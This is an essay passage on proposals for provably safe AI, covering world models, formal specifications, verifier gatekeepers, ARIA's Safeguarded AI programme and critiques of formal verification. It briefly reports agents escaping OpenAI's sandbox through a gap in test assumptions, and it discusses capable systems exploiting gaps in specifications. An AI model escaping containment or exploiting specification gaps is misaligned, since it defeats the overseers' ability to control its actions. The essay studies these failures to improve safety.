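*The First Law of Robotics* (Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, 1994), an earlier attempt to build a "do no harm" rule into software, avoided most of these problems by not defining harm in general. It was inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, but it concerned software agents that carry out instructions on a computer. In one of its examples, an agent told to reduce disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

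Their solution lets the user list conditions that the agent must not disturb. The one for this case is

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

where ∨ means "or". For each f, if it is true at the start that f is on a backup tape or exists as a file, it must still be true after every step of the agent's plan. The agent may delete a file that has a backup, but not the only copy. The rule needs no default utility and no guess about who would have been better off.

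This definition covers only damage that somebody thought of in advance, and as written it is too weak even for that. An agent could satisfy it by erasing a file's contents and leaving the empty file in place, much like the sorting program that returns an empty list.

Some harms are easy to define exactly. Whether a patient has died is rarely in doubt, and the disputes about the two treatments were about which deaths to attribute to the treatment. A rule that a laboratory must never make any substance on a published list of toxins is also exact, and a reviewer can check it line by line, although it does not cover newly invented toxins.

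Some AI proposals rely on narrow substitutes of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), for instance, assumes no definition of harm and leaves the designer to name a harmful event. Its safeguard withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the probability of that event by more than a threshold, compared with withholding it. This comparison also needs a baseline, and the paper assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. According to the paper, the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding is itself dangerous.

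## Proposals for provably safe AI and their specifications

A safeguard can sit between an AI system and its users and withhold risky predictions. Several groups have proposed doing this on a much larger scale, using mathematical proofs to determine what gets through. Each proposal needs a safety property to prove. Some of these properties cover only the items on a list, while others are meant to prevent harm in general.

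### World models, specifications and verifiers

The best-known proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and also Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote the causal definition of harm. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which developers produce from

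- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model is needed because most of what people care about happens outside the computer. "This machine never makes a DNA sequence on the list" is a claim about the machine's output, much like the specification of a sorting program, but "Nobody falls ill because of what this machine makes" also depends on what happens to the DNA afterwards.

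People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and readable. They suggest that the model could instead include a range of possible actions for each person, without probabilities, and that the proof should hold for all of them. Such a model may include behavior that never occurs, which makes the proof harder to find but doesn't invalidate it.

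The guarantee need not be absolute. It can be an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to allow for mistakes in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets the specification for n steps in the model, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

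(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula allows only for mistakes about the world, so leaving a bad outcome out of the specification does not change either figure.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of specification by how much safety each would give if people managed to implement it.

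| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI systems assemble from parts, all of which humans have audited |
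| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalize |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The no-crash property for the 123 libraries and the rule for a safe following distance both fit level 3. A level 7 specification would have to settle every case where the counterfactual and causal definitions of harm disagree.

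Level 4 is a compromise in which the rule "no action injures a person" could be exact, while a trained network would decide which events count as injuries. Reviewers could read the rule but not the network, which would be the most doubtful part of the specification, so they could not tell whether its classifications match their own judgment.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that safety is hard to specify. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires extracting beliefs from a neural network. Developers could also learn a specification from human choices, but many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

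Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for one of its components. Nobody can write an exact rule for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but engineers can state that the car must not hit one. AI systems could also help by producing cases where two candidate specifications give different answers, so that people can decide which answer they want.

### Machines that check proofs before acting

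In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the checks into hardware. Their "provable contracts" are secure devices that allow an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. Such a device could control a drone, an AI chip or a DNA synthesizer. Other contracts would control how people change the rules, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest of these might encode basic human values.

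In Tegmark and Omohundro's main example, terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Their proposal would add a check at every stage. AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", chips would run only certified programs, and synthesizers and drones would need proofs of safety to operate.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that only proof is enough to ensure that powerful AI is safe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. This is a good argument for proving correctly stated properties, but it doesn't help when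 a proven property leaves something out.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They wanted humans to write the specification with help from AI, and in 2023 they considered the last two steps the really hard ones. AI systems have since made those two steps much easier, so writing the specification now looks like the harder part.

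They also answer the objection that this work is premature because nobody can yet formalize "Don't harm humans". They reply that properties that are easy to specify would already make AI much safer, particularly in cybersecurity. For instance, they think it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. It is, but a system that meets this specification could still let in a thief with a stolen password.

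### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, started from the expectation that people would eventually build human-auditable models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. He conceded that it may be impossible to verify fully general AI, but thought that it could help people to specify ambitious tasks and then find solutions with certificates.

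The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate "gatekeepers" in safety-critical industries. A gatekeeper lets an AI system's output through only if the output passes verification. Successful demonstrations were supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only with gatekeepers.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled its strand on training specialized AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The strand's £18 million went to tools for modelling and verification.

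Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme dropped a planned call for projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity its first priority. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include the containment of AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. It still lists energy grids and medical devices as later applications, but it ends in late 2027.

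ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberdefence, and does not mention the difficulty of specifying harm. Still, the programme has moved to a field where specifications are relatively close to mathematics. For example, whether a stranger can read a message is a much clearer question than whether a supply chain serves patients well.

The thesis treats specifications as a central problem. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools to help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. It also asks how the people affected by a specification should decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann mentions one kind of specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Under that baseline,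 failing to help does not count as harm, so a hospital that treated nobody would meet the limit.

### The case against

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that we can prove things only about systems of symbols, so a proof about the physical world is a proof about a rough model of it. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers had used a verification tool to show that its software was free of certain internal bugs. The result did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, about 80% of the risk that a Mars mission fails comes from sources other than software.

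Dickson then considers what it would take to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless. A sequence could do damage as the genome of a virus, for example, or when inserted into a human cell. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, made of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

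The simulation would also need to start from data about a real body. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which people would have to infer from data.

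Misinformation is even harder to specify. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so the modeller would not know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when shown out of context, and it isn't clear whether a specification should count that as misinformation.

Dickson adds an economic argument. A proof that a drone cannot crash, or that a synthesizer cannot make smallpox, would be very valuable today, so if such proofs were remotely practical, we should be able to think of several examples. This argument was stronger when human experts had to write nearly every proof. The proofs of 2026 show that a lack of examples can partly reflect the cost of labor, though they are about software and provide little evidence about drones in the air.

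Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular property-based testing tool Hypothesis, is a more sympathetic critic. An AI agent used property-based testing to find bugs in NumPy and other Python packages. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about claims he considered exaggerated, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) wants verification to be one safety method among several. He makes three main points.

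One objection to these proposals is that neural networks are far too large to verify. Even a small language model has billions of parameters. Also, proofs that treat the parameters as exact real numbers may not apply to the rounded numbers computers use.

Another objection is that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says the proposal that synthesizers should prove DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

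Finally, he argues against the idea that we could use AI only to write verified software and so avoid building general agents. He doubts that ordinary software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks the arrangement is unstable, since anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop: ask it for the best next action, carry it out, and ask again.

### What the guarantees are supposed to cover

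Supporters reply that the critics have attacked a stronger claim than the one they make. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the examples of achievable near-term guarantees are modest:

- a computer that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials;
- a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens;
- AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time.

None of these needs a simulated human body. Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark assumed a list of allowed DNA sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and wanted proof that a rogue AI system could not make any other sequence. They did not mean that a machine should work out which DNA is safe.

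This reply is only partly fair to the critics, who had good reason to read the proposals more broadly. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote "provably safe for humans". The DNA example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the system to reject any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and its world model covers the relationship between molecular structures and disease. Dickson's objection to that version seems right, but it does not apply to the version with a list.

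The gatekeeper approach of Dalrymple and colleagues addresses the point about large neural networks because it does not require anyone to understand how an AI system reaches its output. The system can do any computation, as long as the verifier checks the result. Lean's kernel already checks proofs this way, however they were produced.

A gatekeeper works best when people can inspect the output before it has any effect, as with a program or a DNA sequence, but in a conversation, reading the answer may itself cause harm. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, one critic asks how anyone could specify that an AI system will not exploit human psychology. The model of the reader would have to include every way a person might respond to a text, and it may then be impossible to prove any useful conversation safe.

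Dickson also assumed that supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the ARIA programme, replied that a specification can include a probability of harm, so the guarantee would be a limit on that probability. A guarantee of this kind is more realistic, but the limit still depends on the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others examine them. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also relies on such assumptions, because a list of things that could go wrong is an informal model. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably only if accurate world models are possible. However, a safety proof can require a much better model than a dangerous system does, because the proof has to cover every plan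 the system might choose, while the system needs to predict the results of only one.

### Errors in the safe direction

The strongest reply to the argument from mathematical errors is that a safety specification does not have to match its source exactly. A faithful theorem statement and the intended one imply each other. For a safety rule, it is enough that

if the rule permits x, then x is safe,

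for every action x. The rule may also forbid some safe actions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative specifications of this kind as one way around the difficulty of defining harm.

A mathematician who strengthens a theorem may make it false, as with Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but an engineer can often make a rule stricter because the machine can meet it by doing less.

Suppose a laboratory wants its DNA synthesizer never to make a dangerous pathogen. If the screening rule refuses a harmless order, a researcher loses time and may have to ask for an exception, but if it accepts an order for a dangerous virus, the guarantee has failed. The designers can therefore accept many mistaken refusals to avoid one mistaken approval.

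An exact list of known pathogens would be too weak, because a sequence that differs from a listed one by a few letters might be just as dangerous. A conservative rule adds a margin. For instance, it could refuse any order containing a stretch of 50 letters that differs from a stretch of a listed pathogen in at most five places. DNA has four letters, so the number of sequences that this rules out for each listed stretch is

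1 + 50·3 + 1,225·3² + 19,600·3³ + 230,300·3⁴ + 2,118,760·3⁵ ≈ 534 million.

Each term counts the sequences with a given number of changes. For example, there are 1,225 ways to choose two of the 50 places, with three other letters possible at each. Nobody has to know which of the 534 million sequences are dangerous. The margin also adds few chance matches, because there are about 10³⁰ possible stretches of 50 letters. Most mistaken refusals would probably involve harmless relatives of a pathogen that share some of its genes.

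The designers could choose a stricter or a looser rule. The table compares four options.

| Rule | What reviewers have to get right | Harmless orders refused | Dangerous orders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse exact matches to listed pathogens | The list contains every dangerous sequence | Very few | Any that is not on the list |
| Refuse anything close to a listed pathogen | Everything dangerous is close to something on the list | Some | Any that resembles nothing on the list |
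| Accept only sequences from an approved list | Nothing on the approved list is dangerous | Every new sequence | Only those approved by mistake |
| Refuse everything | Nothing | All | None |

Omohundro proposes an approved list of DNA sequences. Its advantage is that reviewers only have to judge the sequences in front of them and can leave out any they are unsure about, so they don't need a general theory of what makes DNA dangerous.

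If reviewers lean towards caution in this way, a specification can contain many errors and still support a safety guarantee. Counts of unfaithful theorem statements include errors in both directions, so they are not directly comparable with counts of the errors that would break the guarantee.

### What a cautious rule has to contain

A conservative rule doesn't have to identify each bad case, but it has to cover them all, so whoever writes it has to know how far the bad cases extend. Biologists can say a good deal about which known viruses are dangerous. They know much less about sequences that nobody has made yet, some of which may be dangerous without resembling anything on the list. The margin of five letters would not help with those.

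Drawing a boundary around bad advice is much harder than drawing one around dangerous DNA. For DNA, designers can at least list what they fear and add a margin around each item. Bad advice can concern medicine, money, electrical wiring or a marriage, and no obvious feature separates all harmful answers from most useful ones. Even a generous boundary would require designers to understand the vague notion of harm quite well.

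Cautious specifications can also rule out too much useful work. Dalrymple and colleagues mention specifications under which an AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world or to learn anything about it. These might be safe, but most work involves influencing something. The critic who asked about human psychology also asks how much economically valuable work would remain if people limited AI to tasks they could fully verify, and nobody in that exchange seems to have an estimate.

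A synthesizer that accepts only an approved list of DNA sequences would refuse new ones, and much of the point of ordering DNA is to test sequences that nobody has tried. The specification for DNA screening in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the system to accept beneficial sequences as well as reject harmful ones, so a rule that refuses everything would not meet it. Developers could prove only the part about rejection and measure the rest by testing, which would limit the errors that matter to refusals of beneficial sequences.

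A DNA synthesizer is harmless while it is switched off, but in other fields refusing to act can be dangerous. The braking rule at Warsaw was cautious about opening the spoilers in flight, and that caution helped to cause an aircraft to run off the runway. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, and this backup also needs a specification. The medical system they propose, which should give precise diagnoses and effective treatments, has no obviously safe default.

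### Systems that look for gaps

Even a small gap in a rule can matter if a capable system searches through many options. Suppose that a share g of the actions a rule permits are harmful, and that a system considers N permitted actions at random. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is

1 − (1 − g)ᴺ.

If g is one in a million, the chance is 0.01% when the system considers 100 actions and more than 99.99% when it considers ten million. The system will choose the harmful action if that action serves its goal best and nothing else counts against it. A real system would not search at random, so it could find useful gaps much sooner.

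Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, which is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Designers often replace harm with something easier to measure that usually accompanies it. The two can diverge once a system optimizes for the measure, so the paper warns that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning. It also recommends specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. This removes the incentive created by the score, but the system may still do its task better by using a gap in the specification.

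A system can exploit a gap in a specification without looking for one. Aristotle was searching for a proof of Erdős problem 124 and found one for an easy version of the problem. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox also used a gap in the tests' assumptions. When a prover exploits a weak theorem statement, specialists notice and correct it, and lose only some time. If a specification about pathogens has a gap, the first sign of it could be an outbreak.

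If a conservative rule forbids every bad case, no amount of searching will find one that it permits. A measure that is only correlated with safety doesn't guarantee this. The rule "This synthesizer never makes a sequence on this list" can guarantee it, provided the hardware works as modelled, because the list defines the bad cases. Guaranteeing that the synthesizer never makes anything harmful also requires someone to have correctly judged every sequence the rule permits.

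Developers can also search for gaps themselves before anyone relies on the rule, by asking AI systems to find actions that it permits but that people would consider harmful. This should find many mistakes, but someone has to recognize a harmful case when the system produces it. A biologist would recognize smallpox at once, but learning whether a new protein is harmful might take months of laboratory work, and by then the search could have produced thousands more.

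## Whether the mathematical error rate is a lower bound

A DNA-screening rule that refuses a harmless order does not do what its designers wanted, but it puts nobody in danger. The numerical version of the argument from mathematical errors, which treats the error rate for reviewed theorems as a minimum for reviewed safety specifications, ignores this difference. If that minimum is supposed to tell people how much danger remains, the earlier formula for the residual error rate needs another factor:

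r = d × (1 − c) × h.

As before, d is the share of first drafts that are unfaithful, and c is the catch rate, the share of unfaithful drafts that reviewers find and correct. The new factor, h, is the share of the remaining errors that matter, which for a safety property are those that allow a bad outcome. Published counts of misformalized theorems include every kind of mismatch, so h is 1 for those counts.

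Imprecise concepts raise d, and the premises about vagueness say nothing about c or h. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Unfaithful drafts (d) | Catch rate (c) | Errors that matter (h) | Result (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 10% | 50% | 1 | 5% |
| Safety properties, strict review | 30% | 90% | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Safety properties, weaker review | 30% | 60% | 1 | 12% |

The theorem error rate is a lower bound when review is weak, but not when it is strict. If the safety drafts are three times as bad as the theorem drafts, the safety properties still end up better than the theorems once reviewers catch more than 83% of the bad drafts when h is 1, or more than 67% when h is 0.5. Mohammad and Sheikh compared two automatic checks on deliberately altered theorem statements. One caught about 90%, which is above both thresholds, and the other caught about 63%, which is below both.

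h describes the errors that survive review. Suppose that half of the bad safety drafts are too strong and half are too weak. If reviewers catch 90% of each kind, half of the survivors are too weak, and h is 0.5. But a specification that is too strong is usually easier to notice, because the proof fails or the machine refuses to do useful work. If reviewers catch every specification that is too strong and 80% of those that are too weak, they still catch 90% overall, but every survivor is too weak. Then h is 1 and r doubles to 3%. Something like this seems to have happened in miniF2F, where 169 of the 185 faults that Ospanov and colleagues found made the problem easier. Conservative specifications lower h, since more of their errors are needless refusals.

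The table compares one property with one theorem, and few systems have only one property. If a specification has twenty, each with an independent 1.5% chance of an error that matters, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.985²⁰ ≈ 26%.

With four properties, a specification's chance of containing an error already exceeds the 5% for theorems. The same review can therefore leave whole safety specifications with a higher error rate than theorems, even when individual safety properties have a lower one. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A team that misunderstands something about the system may repeat the mistake in several properties, which concentrates the errors in fewer specifications. If all twenty properties were always right or wrong together, the chance of an error in the specification would be 1.5%, the same as for a single property.

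The formula also leaves out the risk that Kang and Kim described, that a real system differs from its model. For example, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that people who verify a security architecture typically assume nobody can break its encryption. If such assumptions had a 5% chance of failing, the 1.5% would become 1 − 0.985 × 0.95, or about 6.4%. This added risk makes it more likely that safety guarantees fail at least as often as theorem statements, but it doesn't show that people misstate safety properties more often than theorems.

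### Precise requirements that people still get wrong

The premise that vaguer concepts lead to worse drafts is plausible, but people also misstate perfectly precise requirements. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example. The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed v goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. Somebody with a background in formal logic wrote

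`◇[0,30] ((v > 100) → □[0,20] (v > 100))`

◇[0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds", and □[0,20] means "at every moment in the next 20 seconds". The formula means that there is a moment in the first 30 seconds such that, if the speed is over 100 at that moment, it stays over 100 for the next 20 seconds.

Every possible vehicle meets this specification, including a parked one. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the whole condition is true there. Otherwise, the speed is over 100 for the entire 30 seconds, and the condition is true at the start. The writer should have used "and" instead of "if … then". The researchers' tool for finding such mistakes catches only some of them.

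That requirement was not vague, and the slip could just as easily have occurred in a theorem. Some safety and security properties may also be easier to state than research mathematics. Cook writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that it is easier to verify that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract limits somebody's liability, than to formalize a research paper. He is writing about the work of verification, not about faithfulness, but a limit on liability is a single amount of money, and there is no obvious reason people would misstate it more often than a theorem about operator algebras.

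Vagueness probably raises d for rules about harm or reasonable care. For rules about speeds, crashes and payments, there is little reason to expect worse drafts than in mathematics. On small programming problems, about 99% of Claude's specifications were arguably valid.

### Agreement about what counts as a mistake

A reviewer who finds a fault in a theorem statement can often prove that it is a fault. Olšák showed in a few lines of Lean that one branch of the Navier–Stokes statement was impossible. By contrast, IronFleet's developers and the researchers who tested it agreed on the facts about the duplicate requests but disagreed about whether the specification was wrong. A reviewer's objection is much less likely to lead to a correction if the author can reasonably reject it.

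Ground truth therefore raises c in mathematics, which helps the argument because the more errors mathematicians catch, the lower r is for theorems, and the more likely it is that r is higher for safety specifications. But the bound also becomes less informative. If review left only one theorem statement in a thousand unfaithful, the rate for safety specifications would very likely be at least 0.1%, but a bound that low would worry hardly anyone.

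### The social process

Mathematics also has expert reviewers, and an argument about program verification explains why they might be hard to replace. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that a proof alone does not make a theorem trustworthy. In its account, a mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If readers like it, they restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. A theorem earns trust through this process, and few theorems get that far. The paper cites an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignores. Even a theorem that gets attention can have a flawed proof for years. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error.

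They argued that nobody would read the long formal proof that a program works, so no such process could develop for software, and program verification was "bound to fail". They also contrasted specifications for algorithms, which are short and can stay the same for centuries, with those for real systems, which are immense and can change every day. For example, computing the payroll of the French national railway required more than 3,000 pay rates.

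In terms of the formula, this implies that c is high for attractive theorems and low for the specifications of working systems. That would support the a fortiori argument if it were right. But the 1979 paper was mostly about proofs, and it was too pessimistic about them. It predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program, but Claude has since produced no-crash proofs for 123 libraries. A kernel can also check a proof that nobody wants to read. The paper's argument still applies to the statements, which the kernel cannot check against what people meant.

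In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to the journal, Maurer distinguished the question of whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification is what users wanted. Only the first question has a mathematical answer. He expected the bugs in verified programs to resemble a work-to-rule, in which employees cause trouble by obeying every rule to the letter. For example, a verified program might send somebody a check for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, added that a formal specification is a kind of program and just as prone to errors, so verification shows only that two encodings agree.

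The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied, in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the paper he was answering had made excellent observations but compared sensible engineers with only the most naive supporters of verification. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan took a similar view in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009). They accepted that people develop both proofs and programs collaboratively, and expected formal verification to support that work.

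Mathlib supports the claim that mathematics benefits from social scrutiny, because its contributors build on one another's formal definitions. Widely shared safety properties, such as memory safety, get similar scrutiny through reuse, but a rule about one factory's valves does not. This scrutiny therefore gives mathematics an advantage over one-off safety rules, but not clearly over shared ones.

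### Formal proofs without readers

Machine checking has also weakened the process inside mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, point out that people who checked a proof line by line also checked, in passing, that the theorem made sense. That review of the statement disappears when a kernel checks the proof.

Kallel and El Louadi compare two releases by OpenAI. In May 2026 the company announced a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a readable version the same day, and the result soon entered the literature. In August OpenAI released ten results with complete Lean proofs. One was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. A critic quickly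 objected that the groups in the proof lacked a property that the conjecture requires, and a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the criticism. Four weeks later the dispute was still open, and Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that an independent specialist had read the formal statement and explained what it meant.

The statement was only 223 lines long, but it had 22 definitions of its own, including those for the algebras and the disputed property. Checking them would take an expert in operator algebras who also reads Lean. The statement files for all ten results contained 218 such definitions, and the project's records listed the development as reviewed by AI agents. Someone at OpenAI may still have read the statements. Two releases from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, and the August results may also have been harder to digest.

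Their account shows that c is not a fixed property of a field, because it depends on how many statements compete for the same readers. If experts can spare H hours a year, an audit takes a hours, and n statements arrive, the experts can audit H/a of them. If they can't audit everything, and an audit finds a share s of the unfaithful statements it covers, then

c = s × H / (a × n).

In an invented example, experts have 2,000 hours for audits, and each audit takes 40 hours and has a 90% chance of catching an unfaithful statement. If 50 statements arrive, the experts can audit them all, and c is 90%. If 500 arrive, they can audit only a tenth, and c is 9%. With d at 10%, the residual error rate rises from 1% to 9.1%, although neither the experts nor the drafts are any worse.

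A large increase in formal mathematics thus makes the lower bound less likely to hold. The more errors mathematicians miss, the higher the error rate for theorems, and the less likely it is that the rate for safety specifications is at least as high. AI reviewers can make up for some of the missing readers, as they did when they found mistakes in 11 of the 50 *Annals* statements after human review. They can do the same for safety specifications, at least where the intended meaning is clear.

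People also review formal code by using it, and a flood of new code can dilute that review. Avigad and colleagues describe a company that used AI to finish a formal proof about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a group of mathematicians had started. The group threw the company's code away after finding that cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again. Avigad and colleagues write that a formal artifact is generally worth little if nobody uses it. A wrong definition in unused code is also unlikely to be noticed.

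### Euler's formula and unsettled definitions

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026), two of the 1979 authors, call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution and argue that human attention cannot keep up with machine-made proofs. They repeat the old prediction that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The certified Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in the same month as their paper, is a counterexample.

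Their question about who checks the definitions is a better one, and they illustrate it with a famous formula. In about 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that a solid with flat faces satisfies

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with diagonal joints at its corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, and the concepts he would have needed to exclude the others did not yet exist. Mathematicians took at least another century to settle which solids the formula covers.

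The example complicates the premise that mathematical concepts are precise. "Polyhedron" became precise because people spent generations finding awkward cases and arguing about them. Most benchmark theorems use concepts already refined this way, so errors in formalizing them show how often people misstate settled ideas. A new definition of harm may be closer to Euler's concept of a polyhedron, which was not yet settled.

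This helps the a fortiori argument for now, but it also suggests that the gap between mathematics and safety depends partly on how long people have had to refine the definitions. Cryptographers' definitions of security, for example, are now quite precise. Definitions of harm may never become that precise, because disagreements about harm are partly about what people value, and there seems to be no counterexample as decisive as the picture frame.

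### How well people review safety rules

There is one direct test of reviewers on safety-related rules, *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). It recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods, for a task based on capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid the red players, which is a safety requirement, and bring a flag home. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with rules for blue's movements in signal temporal logic, a notation similar to the one in the speed example. For each position, they had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

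Participants gave the right answer 45% of the time on average. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who always said they did would have been right about 50% of the time. Participants tended to say that the rules guaranteed a win. They were usually right when this was true and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

The 45% doesn't measure how often people catch bad specifications, because a participant who wrongly said that no plan could follow the rules would still have flagged a bad specification. Most participants were members of the public, and safety engineers who know their system would presumably do better. But familiarity with formal methods was only weakly related to accuracy, and the bias towards approval is worrying because a reviewer with that bias misses the specifications that are too weak.

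Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Vinter and others, in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z had to reason about formulas. When a formula mentioned things in the real world, they fell back on informal reasoning about them. Safety specifications are full of names such as "landed" and "safe distance", which can lead a reviewer to think about the real thing instead of what the formula means. Mathematicians can make the same mistake, as Buzzard's "natural numbers" example shows, but they can look up Lean's definition, and one test case exposes the problem.

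On this evidence, expert review probably favors mathematics, at least when a project has no specialist reviewers of its own. Siu and colleagues searched for papers claiming that people can easily interpret specifications in temporal logic. They found 25 from 2012 to 2022, none of which had tested the claim on people.

### What high stakes can buy

Low stakes keep c low in mathematics, which is a reason to doubt that the mathematical error rate is a lower bound. Mathematicians also tolerate small faults, because a competent reader can repair most of them. William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the standard of correctness needed to get a program to work at all is a couple of orders of magnitude higher than the one mathematicians apply to proofs.

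In 1979, De Millo and colleagues considered whether high stakes could have the opposite effect. Some supporters of verification had conceded that it was too laborious for most programs but thought it worthwhile for air-traffic control, missiles and space exploration. De Millo and colleagues answered that nobody could force themselves to read such verifications, however high the payoff.

That answer is weaker for specifications, which are often short. Anyone could have read the A320's braking condition in a minute, but reading it for longer would not have helped much, because the flaw is hard to see without imagining a landing like the one at Warsaw. Money can also pay for hazard analyses, but those also depend on someone imagining such a landing.

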